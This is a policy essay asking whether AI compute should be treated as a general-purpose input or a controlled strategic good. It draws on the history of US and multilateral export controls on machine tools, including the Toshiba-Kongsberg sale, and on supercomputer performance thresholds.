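# Is AI Compute a General-Purpose Input or a Controlled Strategic Good? Lessons from Machine Tools, Supercomputers and Encryption

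## What is being classified, and what the two labels mean

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialised chips, most of them in large data centres, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful of these chips to China. The restrictions rest on a view of what kind of good a chip is. The same chip can read scans for a hospital, rank pages for a search engine or run simulations for a weapons laboratory, and its design does not determine which. It could be classed as a general-purpose input, like steel or electricity, which is used in so many kinds of production that no single use defines it, or as a controlled strategic good, which needs state permission to be sold abroad because it would add to a rival's power. Governments faced the same choice with machine tools, supercomputers and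 encryption, and each time they began with tight controls and later relaxed them.

Nobody disputes that AI compute has both civilian and military uses. In a 2024 rule on data centres, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of goods with civilian uses, called AI a "quintessential dual-use technology". Supercomputers were also dual-use, having been used to forecast the weather and simulate nuclear tests, as McLoughlin and Fergusson noted in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

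Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), an item is dual-use if it has civilian applications and also military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement ones. Even a truck meets this definition. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) mentions that Soviet forces used trucks from the Western-built Kama River factory to support the invasion of Afghanistan. The term "dual-use" therefore decides very little by itself. Regulators still have to choose which dual-use goods need a licence, for which buyers, and above what level of performance.

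### What compute consists of

The chip is the lowest layer of AI compute. It is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, with fast memory beside it. US rules rate it by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A server combines several chips with an ordinary processor and networking parts. A data centre houses thousands of servers and provides power, cooling and links fast enough for many chips to work on one problem.

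The last form of compute is rented capacity. A customer sends a job over a network to someone else's data centre and gets the result back. This fits poorly with export law, because Congress defined an export mainly as sending an item out of the country, and a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre doesn't move them across a border.

Companies use compute to train AI models and to run them. In training, a large number of chips work together, often for weeks, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Running the finished model, called inference, means using those numbers to answer requests. Each request takes little compute, but a popular model receives a great many. The same chips can often do both jobs. A government that wants to stop a rival from training powerful models, but does not mind it running modest ones, therefore has to consider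 who is buying the chips and how many, because the type of chip does little to distinguish the two uses.

### How a good becomes controlled in the United States

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the authority for controls on dual-use goods. The Arms Export Control Act covers weapons and ammunition, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) names a third source of power, a statute on economic emergencies. The 2018 act allows export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary for one of two purposes. A control must either restrict items that would make a significant contribution to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security, or significantly further US foreign policy or fulfil an international obligation.

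In 1962, as Wallerstein and Snyder recount, Congress amended the older law to cover goods that added to a hostile nation's "military or economic potential", which came close to a licence for economic warfare. The 2018 wording omits economic potential. An official who wants to withhold a chip merely because it would make a rival's economy more productive therefore has to justify doing so on other grounds, either foreign policy or the military use a richer rival could make of the chip.

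From the statute, control reaches a particular shipment in steps.

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, and an exporter begins by finding the item on it. The *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* sets out ten categories, among them electronics (3), computers (4) and telecommunications and information security (5). Each category has the same five groups, from equipment (A) to technology (E). An entry's code combines its category and group with a number, so 3A090, the main entry for AI chips, is number 090 under electronics equipment. Servers built around such chips have their own entry in the computers category, 4A090.

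Most entries for advanced goods contain a control threshold, a measured level above which the good falls under the entry. The measure may be the accuracy of a machine tool, the key length of an encryption product or, for an AI chip, chiefly its total processing performance (TPP). Officials care about what a buyer could do with the good, but they use the threshold as a proxy because a customs form can only record the good's properties.

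The exporter then checks the destination. Each entry carries one or more of fourteen reasons for control, such as national security, nuclear non-proliferation or regional stability. The Country Chart is a grid with countries down the side and reasons along the top, and an X in a cell means that the exporter needs a licence. In a BIS example, an exporter wants to send an item to Chad under an invented entry with national security and anti-terrorism controls. Chad has an X only for national security, but one X is enough to require a licence. For some entries, including those for AI chips, BIS states the destinations directly instead of using the chart.

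The exporter may still avoid applying for a licence by using a licence exception, a standing permission to export under certain conditions. In the Chad example, the exception for low-value shipments doesn't apply because the shipment is worth more than the $5,000 limit, but the entry allows another exception, and the exporter then checks its terms.

If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence. Congress asked officials to decide within about 30 days and forbade them to charge a fee. The likely outcome depends on the review policy. Officials applying a presumption of denial refuse unless there is a special reason to agree, while in case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. This difference affects whether firms apply at all. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents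 from presumed denial to case-by-case review, and officials predicted about 100 more applications a year as a result.

The last step, an end-use control, requires a licence because of what the buyer will do with a good, or who the buyer is, and not only because of the good's specifications. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule on rented chips, is one example. BIS could not easily call the renting itself an export, so it attached the licence requirement to the shipment of chips to the data centre. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems,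 the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it saw no comparable threat in them. The same chip in the same data centre can therefore be controlled or not, depending on the program it runs.

### Lists in common: CoCom and Wassenaar

A national export control list achieves little if other countries sell the same goods. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris to agree on what they would all withhold from the Soviet bloc. Member governments could propose exceptions for particular sales until 1979, when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan led them to adopt a "no exceptions" policy towards the Soviet Union. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the American list differed from CoCom's from the start, and the United States controlled many items alone, especially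 where it had a near monopoly. It also put pressure on other countries through a 1951 law that threatened to cut off economic aid to those that would not cooperate.

CoCom ended in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed it in 1996. Wassenaar's members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, but participation is voluntary and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Many entries on the American list implement a Wassenaar entry, while others are unilateral. In the 2018 act, Congress said that multilateral controls are the most effective, and that unilateral controls on widely available goods are generally less effective at keeping those goods from buyers.

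### What each label leads governments to do

The two labels are easiest to tell apart by how officials act on them. Officials who treat compute as a controlled strategic good keep a list, require licences, investigate customers and punish evasion. They judge success by whether the rival has less or worse compute than it would otherwise have had. One stated purpose of the 2018 act is to preserve the "qualitative military superiority of the United States."

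Officials who treat compute as a general-purpose input want to know how many people can use it and at what price. They therefore treat it as infrastructure, through public provision, subsidies, building permits or rules on access. The economic reasoning is that much of the benefit of such a good comes from what its users make with it. These officials judge success by how widely compute is used, including for purposes that no official foresaw.

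A good may well be both general-purpose and controlled, since the first label describes its range of uses and the second its legal position. The aims behind the labels conflict over exports, because a foreign sale that spreads use and pays for the next generation of chips may also narrow the gap with rivals. Congress put both concerns into the 2018 act, which requires that American companies stay competitive in global markets and that officials keep checking whether the controls damage that position. When BIS (2026) announced the rule on rented chips, it said in a single sentence that it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and to keeping sensitive technology from being exploited against the United States.

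### The range in between

There are several levels of control between free trade and refusal, and AI chips have been subject to most of them. The loosest control on a listed good is an exception that the exporter can use without asking anyone. Notification is one step tighter. BIS's *License exceptions* describes an exception for advanced computing chips that an exporter may use only after telling BIS in advance. The November 2024 version, set out in BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* (2024), covered some advanced chips bound for China but excluded the top tier designed or marketed for data centres.

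A government can also approve the buyer instead of each sale. Under its 2024 data-centre rule, BIS could approve a trusted operator to receive nearly all the controlled items a data centre needs.

The next step on the range is a licence with conditions. To get case-by-case review for an H200 sale to China, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, that its total shipments to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what it ships to American customers, and that the buyer will screen remote users. A laboratory in the United States must also test samples before the chips leave. A presumption of denial is stricter still, and BIS kept it for the same H200 when the customer is a Chinese company's branch in a third country. An exporter may therefore have a better chance of selling the chip into China than to a Chinese company's branch abroad. That difference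 is hard to explain by anything about the chip, because a sale's position on the range depends more on the buyer, place and purpose than on the good.

A good can therefore be strategic without any government denying it to anyone. Export controls do not restrict an American hospital that buys chips for use at home, and many foreign buyers get theirs under a licence or an exception. Some controls were not aimed at an enemy. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the United States kept its wartime export restrictions from 1945 to 1947 largely because chemicals, raw materials and food were scarce. "Short supply" is still one of the fourteen reasons for control, and the H200 conditions on American orders closely resemble it, although BIS adopted them on national security grounds.

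Infrastructure is regulated too. Electricity is the clearest example, since governments want everyone to have it and still regulate it heavily. Data centres are now coming under some of the same rules. *FERC ordered reliability rules for data centers and other large computing loads* (2026), from the policy site Modern Action, reports that the US energy regulator has told the body that writes grid reliability standards to produce standards for large computing sites by the end of 2026. Those rules concern the reliability of the electricity supply, not who the data centres' customers are.

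### Foreign availability, the usual way off the list

Decontrol is the removal of a good's licence requirement. It usually happens because buyers can get the good elsewhere, which officials call foreign availability, and rarely because the good has stopped being useful to armies. Congress first recommended in 1969 that licensing take foreign availability into account, and in the 2018 act it told the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing it.

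BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, written under an older statute from 1979, sets four tests. The restricted country must actually be able to get the item, by making it or importing it from a third country. The source must be outside the United States, the quality must be comparable to the controlled item's, and the quantity must be sufficient. For a restricted country, BIS defines "sufficient" by military need, so a country whose factories could equip its armed forces would pass this test even if its private companies went short. If all four tests are met, the Commerce Secretary lifts the national security control unless the president overrides the finding, in which case the president must negotiate with the supplying governments to close off the source.

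The procedure was used in 2014 and 2015 for anisotropic plasma dry etching tools, which cut fine vertical features into silicon with ionised gas. SEMI, a trade association of chip-equipment makers, told BIS that China already produced them. BIS staff visited a Chinese manufacturer of the tools and a Chinese chip factory that used one. In a Federal Register notice (2015), the Commerce Department found that the control could no longer achieve its purpose, and it sent the State Department a proposal to delete the entry from the Wassenaar list. Deleting a multilateral entry requires other governments' consent, so BIS also used its own authority to make the tools eligible for a licence exception for civilian buyers.

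Such loosening can be reversed. In October 2022 BIS imposed new controls on chipmaking equipment bound for China, and it updated them a year later (BIS, 2023).

This route to decontrol fits AI chips poorly. The formal procedure covers only items controlled for national security reasons, and it expressly excludes encryption items moved from the munitions list. BIS bases its licensing policy for AI chips on a different reason, regional stability. A company that could prove that China made an equal chip in sufficient quantity would have a strong argument against the control, but the procedure would not entitle it to a decision.

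## Machine tools: accuracy limits and rival suppliers

Machine tools cut or shape metal and other hard materials. They are a very general-purpose input, because factories use them to make parts for cars, aircraft engines, medical devices and other machine tools. In a computer numerically controlled (CNC) tool, a dedicated computer steers the cutter along a programmed path. Each independent direction of movement is an axis. Simpler tools have three axes and move left and right, forward and back, and up and down. A five-axis tool adds two axes of rotation, which tilt or turn the cutter or the workpiece, and can move along all five at once. This keeps the cutter at the right angle to a curved surface and lets the tool finish a complicated part without an operator stopping to reposition it. Each repositioning takes time and adds error.

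Machine tools have both civilian and military uses. In *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools*, a study for the US Commerce Department, Watts, Bolton and Miller (2009) found export licence applications for five-axis tools that would make artificial insemination equipment for cattle and shoe-sole moulds. The Defense Department's list of military uses for machine tools included submarine propellers, turbine blades, gyroscope parts and nuclear weapons.

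### Why regulators count axes

Regulators based the control threshold for machine tools on two properties that limit what a tool can cut. The number of axes a tool can move together determines which shapes it can make. Positioning accuracy, measured in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), determines how closely the part matches its design. In the early 1980s, CoCom's members had agreed not to sell the Soviet bloc any machine tool with three or more independent axes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

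*Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008), a study the Pentagon commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, traces the thinking behind these limits to a 1976 task force report, known as the Bucy report after its chairman. The task force advised officials to focus less on finished products and more on design and manufacturing know-how, including the "keystone" equipment that makes weapons possible.

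By the 2000s American officials were using both accuracy and axis count to decide which machine tools to control. Van Atta and colleagues describe a list that covered multi-axis lathes accurate to six micrometres and three-axis grinders accurate to four. Watts and colleagues explain that mills and grinders with five axes needed a licence regardless of their accuracy.

Firms could legally get round both limits. If a Chinese customer wanted only two-dimensional parts, a maker could avoid the stricter controls by building a four-axis design that moved in two axes. Accuracy depends partly on speed, so a buyer who could not get a machine accurate to four micrometres could buy a fast one rated at seven and run it slowly to get four.

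### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

A submarine survives by being hard to hear, and its propeller is one of its loudest parts. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes two sources of the noise. The blades change the water pressure around them, which causes cavitation, the formation and collapse of bubbles. They also produce distinct tones as they cut through the wakes of parts that stick out from the hull. A smooth blade with an exactly calculated curve is quieter, but its surface bends in several directions at once. A machine tool with five or more axes can follow that curve, while one with few axes leaves ridges that workers have to grind away by hand.

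The Soviet navy learned from the spy ring of John Walker, a US Navy submariner, how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. Soviet buyers then looked for better machine tools in the West. In 1980 the trade organisation Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a company 50.8 per cent owned by Toshiba Corporation. They settled on the MBP-110, which could move nine axes at once and shape propellers 30 feet (about nine metres) across. Each machine stood two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers and software to run them. The 1981 deal covered four machines for about $17 million.

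CoCom's rules plainly banned the sale, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was shipping a simpler two-axis model to an electricity utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers would control that simpler machine. Both governments issued licences, and no Japanese official noticed that the machines on the dock did not match the permit. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, which had two in place by December 1983. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviets four five-axis propeller mills for $10.7 million, disguised as drilling machines, and these were running by late 1984.

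Accounts differ on how the scheme was discovered. Japanese officials said Wako Koeki's Moscow manager had demanded money to keep quiet and, when nobody paid, wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. The public learned of it in the spring of 1987.

The Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, and King's College London puts the resulting loss at more than $100 million. It also barred the export broker, C. Itoh, from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned. In the criminal case, a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine only about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* (1988). The convictions covered only spare parts and software,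 because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines themselves had run out. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

Both governments had relied on the exporters' word and had few people to check it. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences. Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom rules and promised to raise the number to 80, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488 staff.

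### How much damage it did

American officials and politicians made very large claims about the damage. A Pentagon official told reporters that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next 15 to 20 years to compensate. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but could now hear them only from 10 miles.

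Toshiba replied that the Soviets already had such technology. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba* (1987), a report by the company's American law firm cited employees who had seen milling machines from the French company Forest Line when they went to install their own in 1983. An official of the French parent firm said he knew of no such sale but did not rule out deliveries in the 1970s. An American government source accepted that the French machines were there but said the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in".

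The dates are too uncertain for that answer to settle the matter. Toshiba's machines cannot have quietened any submarine that was already quiet by 1983, but by the time of the convictions in 1988, American authorities had contradicted one another on whether the propellers improved before or after the sale. Wrubel reports that they also first blamed the nine-axis machines, then decided that the five-axis ones had cut the submarine propellers and the larger ones had been used for aircraft carriers. King's College London found damage estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range so wide that it shows little except that people were alarmed. The Soviet engineers very probably got better propellers out of the deal, but nobody has shown how much it contributed to the submarines' new quietness.

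The French connection was believable partly because France had bypassed CoCom before. In 1976 the American firm Cyril Bath asked the US government for permission to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The government refused, then relented because France was selling the Soviets similar ones. CoCom still blocked the sale because France would not admit to having supplied any.

### The 2009 assessment of five-axis tools

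Twenty years after the Toshiba case, American officials worried mainly about China, and more about lawful competition than smuggling. Watts and colleagues, working for BIS, surveyed all 20 companies that could make five-axis tools in the United States, 109 distributors and 78 of their customers. They also used BIS's licence records for 2001–2007, trade statistics, manufacturers' brochures and interviews at trade fairs.

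One reason for the study was evidence on Chinese and Taiwanese suppliers that AMT, the American machine tool makers' trade association, had given BIS. AMT is an interested party, since its members wanted to sell more machines abroad. In *Export controls spin out of control*, Paul Freedenberg, its vice president for government relations, recalls that he had spent a decade telling Pentagon officials that the five-axis tool was a mature technology nearly 40 years old.

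Outright refusals were rare. BIS approved 184 of 217 applications for five-axis tools, denied three and returned the other 30, mostly for lack of information. Exporters used only 23 per cent of the 148 licences issued from 2004 to 2007, but one company held 90 of them and used six. Without that company the rate was 48 per cent, about normal for BIS licences, so the low overall rate is not strong evidence of sales lost to delay. The makers estimated that controls had cost them $95.8 million in sales between 2005 and 2008, equal to about 8 per cent of their actual five-axis sales, and a single company accounted for $65 million of that.

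Watts and colleagues had to base their market-share figures on trade statistics that mix five-axis tools with many simpler machines, so the figures describe the wider industry.

| Exporter | Exports 2002 ($m) | Exports 2007 ($m) | Share of world exports, 2002 | Share of world exports, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,114 | 4,382 | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| Japan | 1,590 | 3,846 | 19.9% | 22.4% |
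| Taiwan | 549 | 1,545 | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| Italy | 829 | 1,516 | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Switzerland | 547 | 877 | 6.9% | 5.1% |
| United States | 594 | 740 | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| South Korea | 133 | 478 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| China | 104 | 400 | 1.3% | 2.3% |

American exports grew by a quarter while the world total more than doubled. China's nearly quadrupled, from a small base.

America's allies controlled the same machines under Wassenaar but handled licence applications differently. For a sale to China, American exporters waited about three and a half months on average, and a third of the licences took five months or more. Swiss firms waited two to four weeks. Other European and Japanese firms waited about three months, only slightly less than the American average, although firms that Van Atta and colleagues interviewed described waits of weeks. American exporters had a stronger complaint about uncertainty.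 Foreign officials would often tell a company before it closed a sale whether a licence was likely, so it could promise delivery and start building, but American officials gave no such guidance. Some European makers advertised at trade fairs that their customers could avoid American licensing.

Allied controls sometimes blocked American buyers too. In two cases, Japanese companies or officials refused to sell five-axis tools to a US government user and a defence contractor because the work was nuclear.

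Watts and colleagues judged foreign availability by the four tests that BIS uses before it lifts a control. They found 45 companies making 183 models of five-axis mill and related machines, with 22 companies in Taiwan, 20 in China and one each in Brazil, India and Russia. None had received American technology under the relevant licences, and the Chinese and Taiwanese firms made enough to supply other countries, including Russia, where American exporters could not sell without a licence. Some had bought expertise abroad. Dalian Machine Tool Group, China's largest maker, acquired 70 per cent of the German firm Zimmerman in 2005. A Dalian representative said at a fair in 2007 that the Chinese military bought its five-axis tools.

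Comparable quality was the hardest test to apply. The toolmakers surveyed said the best measure was volumetric accuracy, meaning accuracy throughout the whole space in which a tool works, but it had no widely adopted standard. Watts and colleagues used accuracy along a straight line instead, though most Chinese and Taiwanese makers published no figure for it or did not say which standard they had used. Among smaller machines with published figures under the main international standard, Chinese models ranged from 8 to 12 micrometres and American ones from 3 to 35. The evidence therefore shows that China could make ordinary five-axis mills, but not that it could match the best American ones. The data on grinders were too sparse to support a conclusion.

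Because of this gap, Watts and colleagues mainly recommended that BIS let exporters sell the less precise mills under a licence exception, and that it persuade Wassenaar's members and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear-related goods, to add an accuracy threshold to the axis count. They also asked for faster handling of Chinese cases, and for makers to build protection against diversion into their machines. Several Japanese companies already fitted sensors that disabled a machine if anyone moved it after installation.

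The trade press thought this was too timid. American Machinist's *We told you so*, which gave AMT's position, complained that the proposals repeated advice officials had already ignored. It predicted that little would change within three years.

### Why the American industry shrank

James Lewis of the think tank CSIS, who argues that export controls usually backfire, blames them for the industry's decline. According to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, most toolmakers went out of business because the United States tightened its rules on them after the Soviet sale. CEPA's *H200 a Perspective on Export Control Failures* repeats the claim as a warning about AI chips.

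The dates do not fit well with the claim that a sudden tightening of export controls killed the American machine tool industry. Van Atta and colleagues found that American toolmakers had been losing ground at home and abroad since 1960, and that their share of world production had fallen from over 20 per cent to about 5. Imports, mostly Japanese, surged in the boom around 1980 and kept their share in the slump that followed. In 1986, before the Toshiba story broke, President Reagan authorised talks with Japan and Taiwan on limiting their machine tool sales to the United States. Van Atta and colleagues also describe the controls as "very consistent over the last half century", which makes a sudden tightening unlikely.

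They put the direct cost at only 1 to 2 per cent of the industry's revenue, or roughly $50 million a year. Nearly all of this was lost sales to Chinese customers who would probably have got a licence but bought from Europe to avoid the wait. Exporters spent a further 1 to 2 per cent of sales on paperwork. Much of this evidence came from AMT's statistics and from interviews with toolmakers, who had a strong incentive to make the damage look large.

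To check the estimate, they built a gravity model, so called because it resembles Newton's law. It predicts one country's exports to another as follows:

exports = A × (exporter's production) × (importer's consumption) × (distance)^b

They fitted A and b to 273 observations of trade among eight countries from 1994 to 2004, leaving out American exports and Chinese imports so that the controls would not distort the baseline. The fitted b was −0.433, so doubling the distance cuts trade by about a quarter. American sales to China were 6 per cent above the prediction, though they should have been well below it if controls were holding them back. American exports to Germany, which needed no licence, were 51 per cent below the prediction.

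The model takes American production as given, so it would miss any damage that had already shrunk the industry. It also uses dollar totals, which can hide lost sales of the most advanced machines. Van Atta and colleagues are less sure of their answer for the 1980s, because American firms sold almost nothing to the Soviet Union, which was then, at least on paper, the world's largest buyer of machine tools. The Swiss grinder maker Hauser made more than half its sales in the Eastern bloc and used the high profits there to subsidise its prices in the West. It nearly went bankrupt when the Soviet government collapsed without paying its bills.

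Domestic sales, which needed no export licence, are better evidence against Lewis. Watts and colleagues found that American makers' domestic sales of five-axis tools fell by 19 per cent between 2005 and 2008, while their exports rose by 38 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the models that American customers bought were imports. Those customers rated foreign machines higher for precision, spindle speed and electronic controls, and some knew of no American maker that could meet their needs.

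Van Atta and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the industry's own choices. During the car industry's retooling boom in the late 1970s, American toolmakers had order backlogs of up to five years and neglected smaller customers, who switched to Japanese machines and stayed with them. Conglomerates had bought many of the American firms and put short-term profit ahead of new products. American firms preferred to build expensive custom machines, while Japanese firms sold standard machines that were cheaper and more reliable, and later used software to adapt them. German and Swiss makers held the high-precision end of the market. Exchange rates may also have mattered, but Van Atta and colleagues mention them only in passing and do not estimate their effect.

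Lewis's argument is stronger for high-end tools. Multinational owners were moving development of advanced tools from the United States to Europe because European factories could sell to China more easily, and the lathe maker Hardinge stopped making digital controls because of export rules. Van Atta and colleagues concluded that export controls had "completely failed" to preserve American leadership in machine tools, but had not caused its loss.

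### The list since 2009

Wassenaar's members revise their lists every year, and after one such round the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended 2B001, the American entry for machine tools, in the Federal Register rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). At least part of the rules now uses a measure of precision as well as the axis count. For the technology used to develop or produce these tools, BIS singles out machines, including five-axis ones, with a "unidirectional positioning repeatability" of 0.9 micrometres or better. This measures how closely a tool returns to the same point when it approaches from the same side. Watts and colleagues had proposed a different measure for a similar purpose, which was to separate the finest machines from the many that merely have five axes.

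Officials have since used machine tool licences for a purpose unrelated to precision. In 2025, after China cut off rare earth exports during a trade dispute, the Trump administration suspended licences it had already issued for machine tools and aviation equipment, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. Chinese factories bought only 12 of the 515 five-axis mills that the United States exported between 2005 and 2007, and they have had domestic suppliers since at least 2009.

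## Supercomputers: a speed threshold raised a thousandfold

Factories in a dozen or so countries made machine tools, but in the early 1980s nearly all supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day, came from the United States and Japan. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports. CoCom already restricted sales to communist states, and the new agreement extended the restrictions to non-communist ones. It ruled out sales to buyers known to be developing weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe it as the first multilateral attempt to limit the spread of weapons by controlling supercomputers.

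Even two supplier countries found it hard to keep a common limit. Both governments set their limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which engineers calculate from a computer's design without running a test. In 1993 the United States unilaterally raised the limit under the agreement to 2,000 MTOPS. The Japanese government protested and raised its limit only to 1,500.

### The limit and the country tiers

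In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer rated above 195 MTOPS. Ten years later the limit for sales to China and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times higher. According to *Export Controls* (2002), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), presidents revised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, mostly in the last two years of that period. The table lists the main steps and the dates the government announced them.

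| Announced | Licence needed for China and Russia above (MTOPS) | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Same limit for all exports |
| 1993–94 | 1,500 | US limit of 2,000 under the agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers | Four country tiers; limit of 10,000 for tier 2 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers (from early 2000), 12,300 for civilian buyers | Tier 2 limit rises to 20,000 |
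| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Tier 2 limit rises to about 30,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Separate military and civilian limits end during 2000; tier 2 limit rises to 45,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tiers 1 and 2 merge |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | In force from March 2002 |

The 1996 rules sorted countries into four tiers by how much each worried American officials, and BIS revived this approach for AI chips in its 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. Buyers in tier 1 (Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand) needed no licence for a computer of any speed. Tier 2 covered South America, South Korea, much of south-east Asia and a few former Eastern bloc states. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Officials refused nearly all sales to tier 4, which consisted of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

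GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) lists six factors officials considered when they assigned a country to a tier: its weapons programmes, its membership of non-proliferation agreements, the quality of its own export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions and its licensing history. The controls on a computer then depended on its speed together with the country's tier and, in tier 3, the buyer's line of work.

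The limits rose largely because ordinary computers got faster. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 limit. The new limits also quickly reduced the number of licences. The Commerce Department approved 395 applications for high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. It denied one application in fiscal 1995 and six in fiscal 1997, so refusals were as rare as for five-axis machine tools.

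### Three premises for a workable control

The Commerce and Defense Departments paid for the study behind the 1996 tiers. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, writing for Stanford University's arms control centre, tested whether the controls still rested on sound premises. A follow-up, Goodman, Wolcott and colleagues' *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), sets out three that must all hold:

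- Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and without them a country can solve those problems badly or not at all.
- Some countries that worry the United States have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems.
- High-performance computers have features that let a government control them effectively.

The third premise sets a floor for the limit, because officials gain nothing by controlling computers that buyers can get anyway. The first premise sets a ceiling, because a limit above the speed that the important military problems require no longer protects anything. A sensible limit lies between the two, if the floor is below the ceiling. The second premise determines whether that range matters, since a country without weapons scientists could do little with the machine.

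Goodman and colleagues concluded that American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control anywhere in the world in 1995, and that machines of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. Many American military programmes ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above, so in 1995 there was still a narrow gap between the computers that could not be controlled and those these programmes used. The 7,000 limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 matched the level Goodman and colleagues expected to be beyond control by 1997. The 2,000 limit for military buyers was well below that level, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at it.

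Goodman and colleagues judged how controllable a computer was by six features: its power, how easily an owner could upgrade it, its size, the number sold, whether dealers sold it, and the price of the smallest version. It is easy to track a few dozen room-sized machines that need the maker's engineers to keep them running, but nobody can track thousands of desk-sized machines sold through dealers. The group also estimated that a computer became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, because owners then began replacing it and makers lost track of the old machines.

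By 1998 they thought controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had many military uses, but it was much harder to find one that was extremely important, that a worrying country would probably pursue, and that needed more computing power than the country could get anyway. The American uses they listed had widely varying requirements. Designers of a new strike aircraft used machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and modelling the sea floor for submarine design took 8,000 to 9,000. Simulating turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions took at least 15,500, and three-dimensional simulation of the shocks inside a nuclear weapon took 46,000 to 76,000. As the floor rose, it passed these requirements one after another.

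These figures record what American scientists used, which may be more than they needed. In a 1999 report to Congress, the White House acknowledged that users tend to take the fastest machine they can afford. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, and that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. The Commerce Department cited such cases to argue that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. The Defense Department disagreed and listed high-performance computing among the technologies critical to modern warfare.

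The best evidence on the second premise came from the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Its June 1998 study found that the value of a fast computer to a weapons programme depended heavily on data from past nuclear tests, because simulations must be checked against real explosions. A country new to nuclear weapons could work on its simple designs with personal computers. Russia had tested so much that faster machines would add less. India and Pakistan had just tested weapons, so machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS were now more useful to them. China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned testing. In 2001 the department's nuclear security agency added that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers, but the January 2002 limit was nineteen times that figure.

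### What the auditors found

GAO examined three of the increases, in 1998, 1999 and 2002, and each time it found the government's reasons weak. In 1998 it criticised the Stanford study for asserting that controlling the slower machines would cost too much without estimating the cost. The study's figures for the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. The departments had also asked for an assessment of what countries such as China could do with the machines, but the study did not include one because the government did not collect the data systematically.

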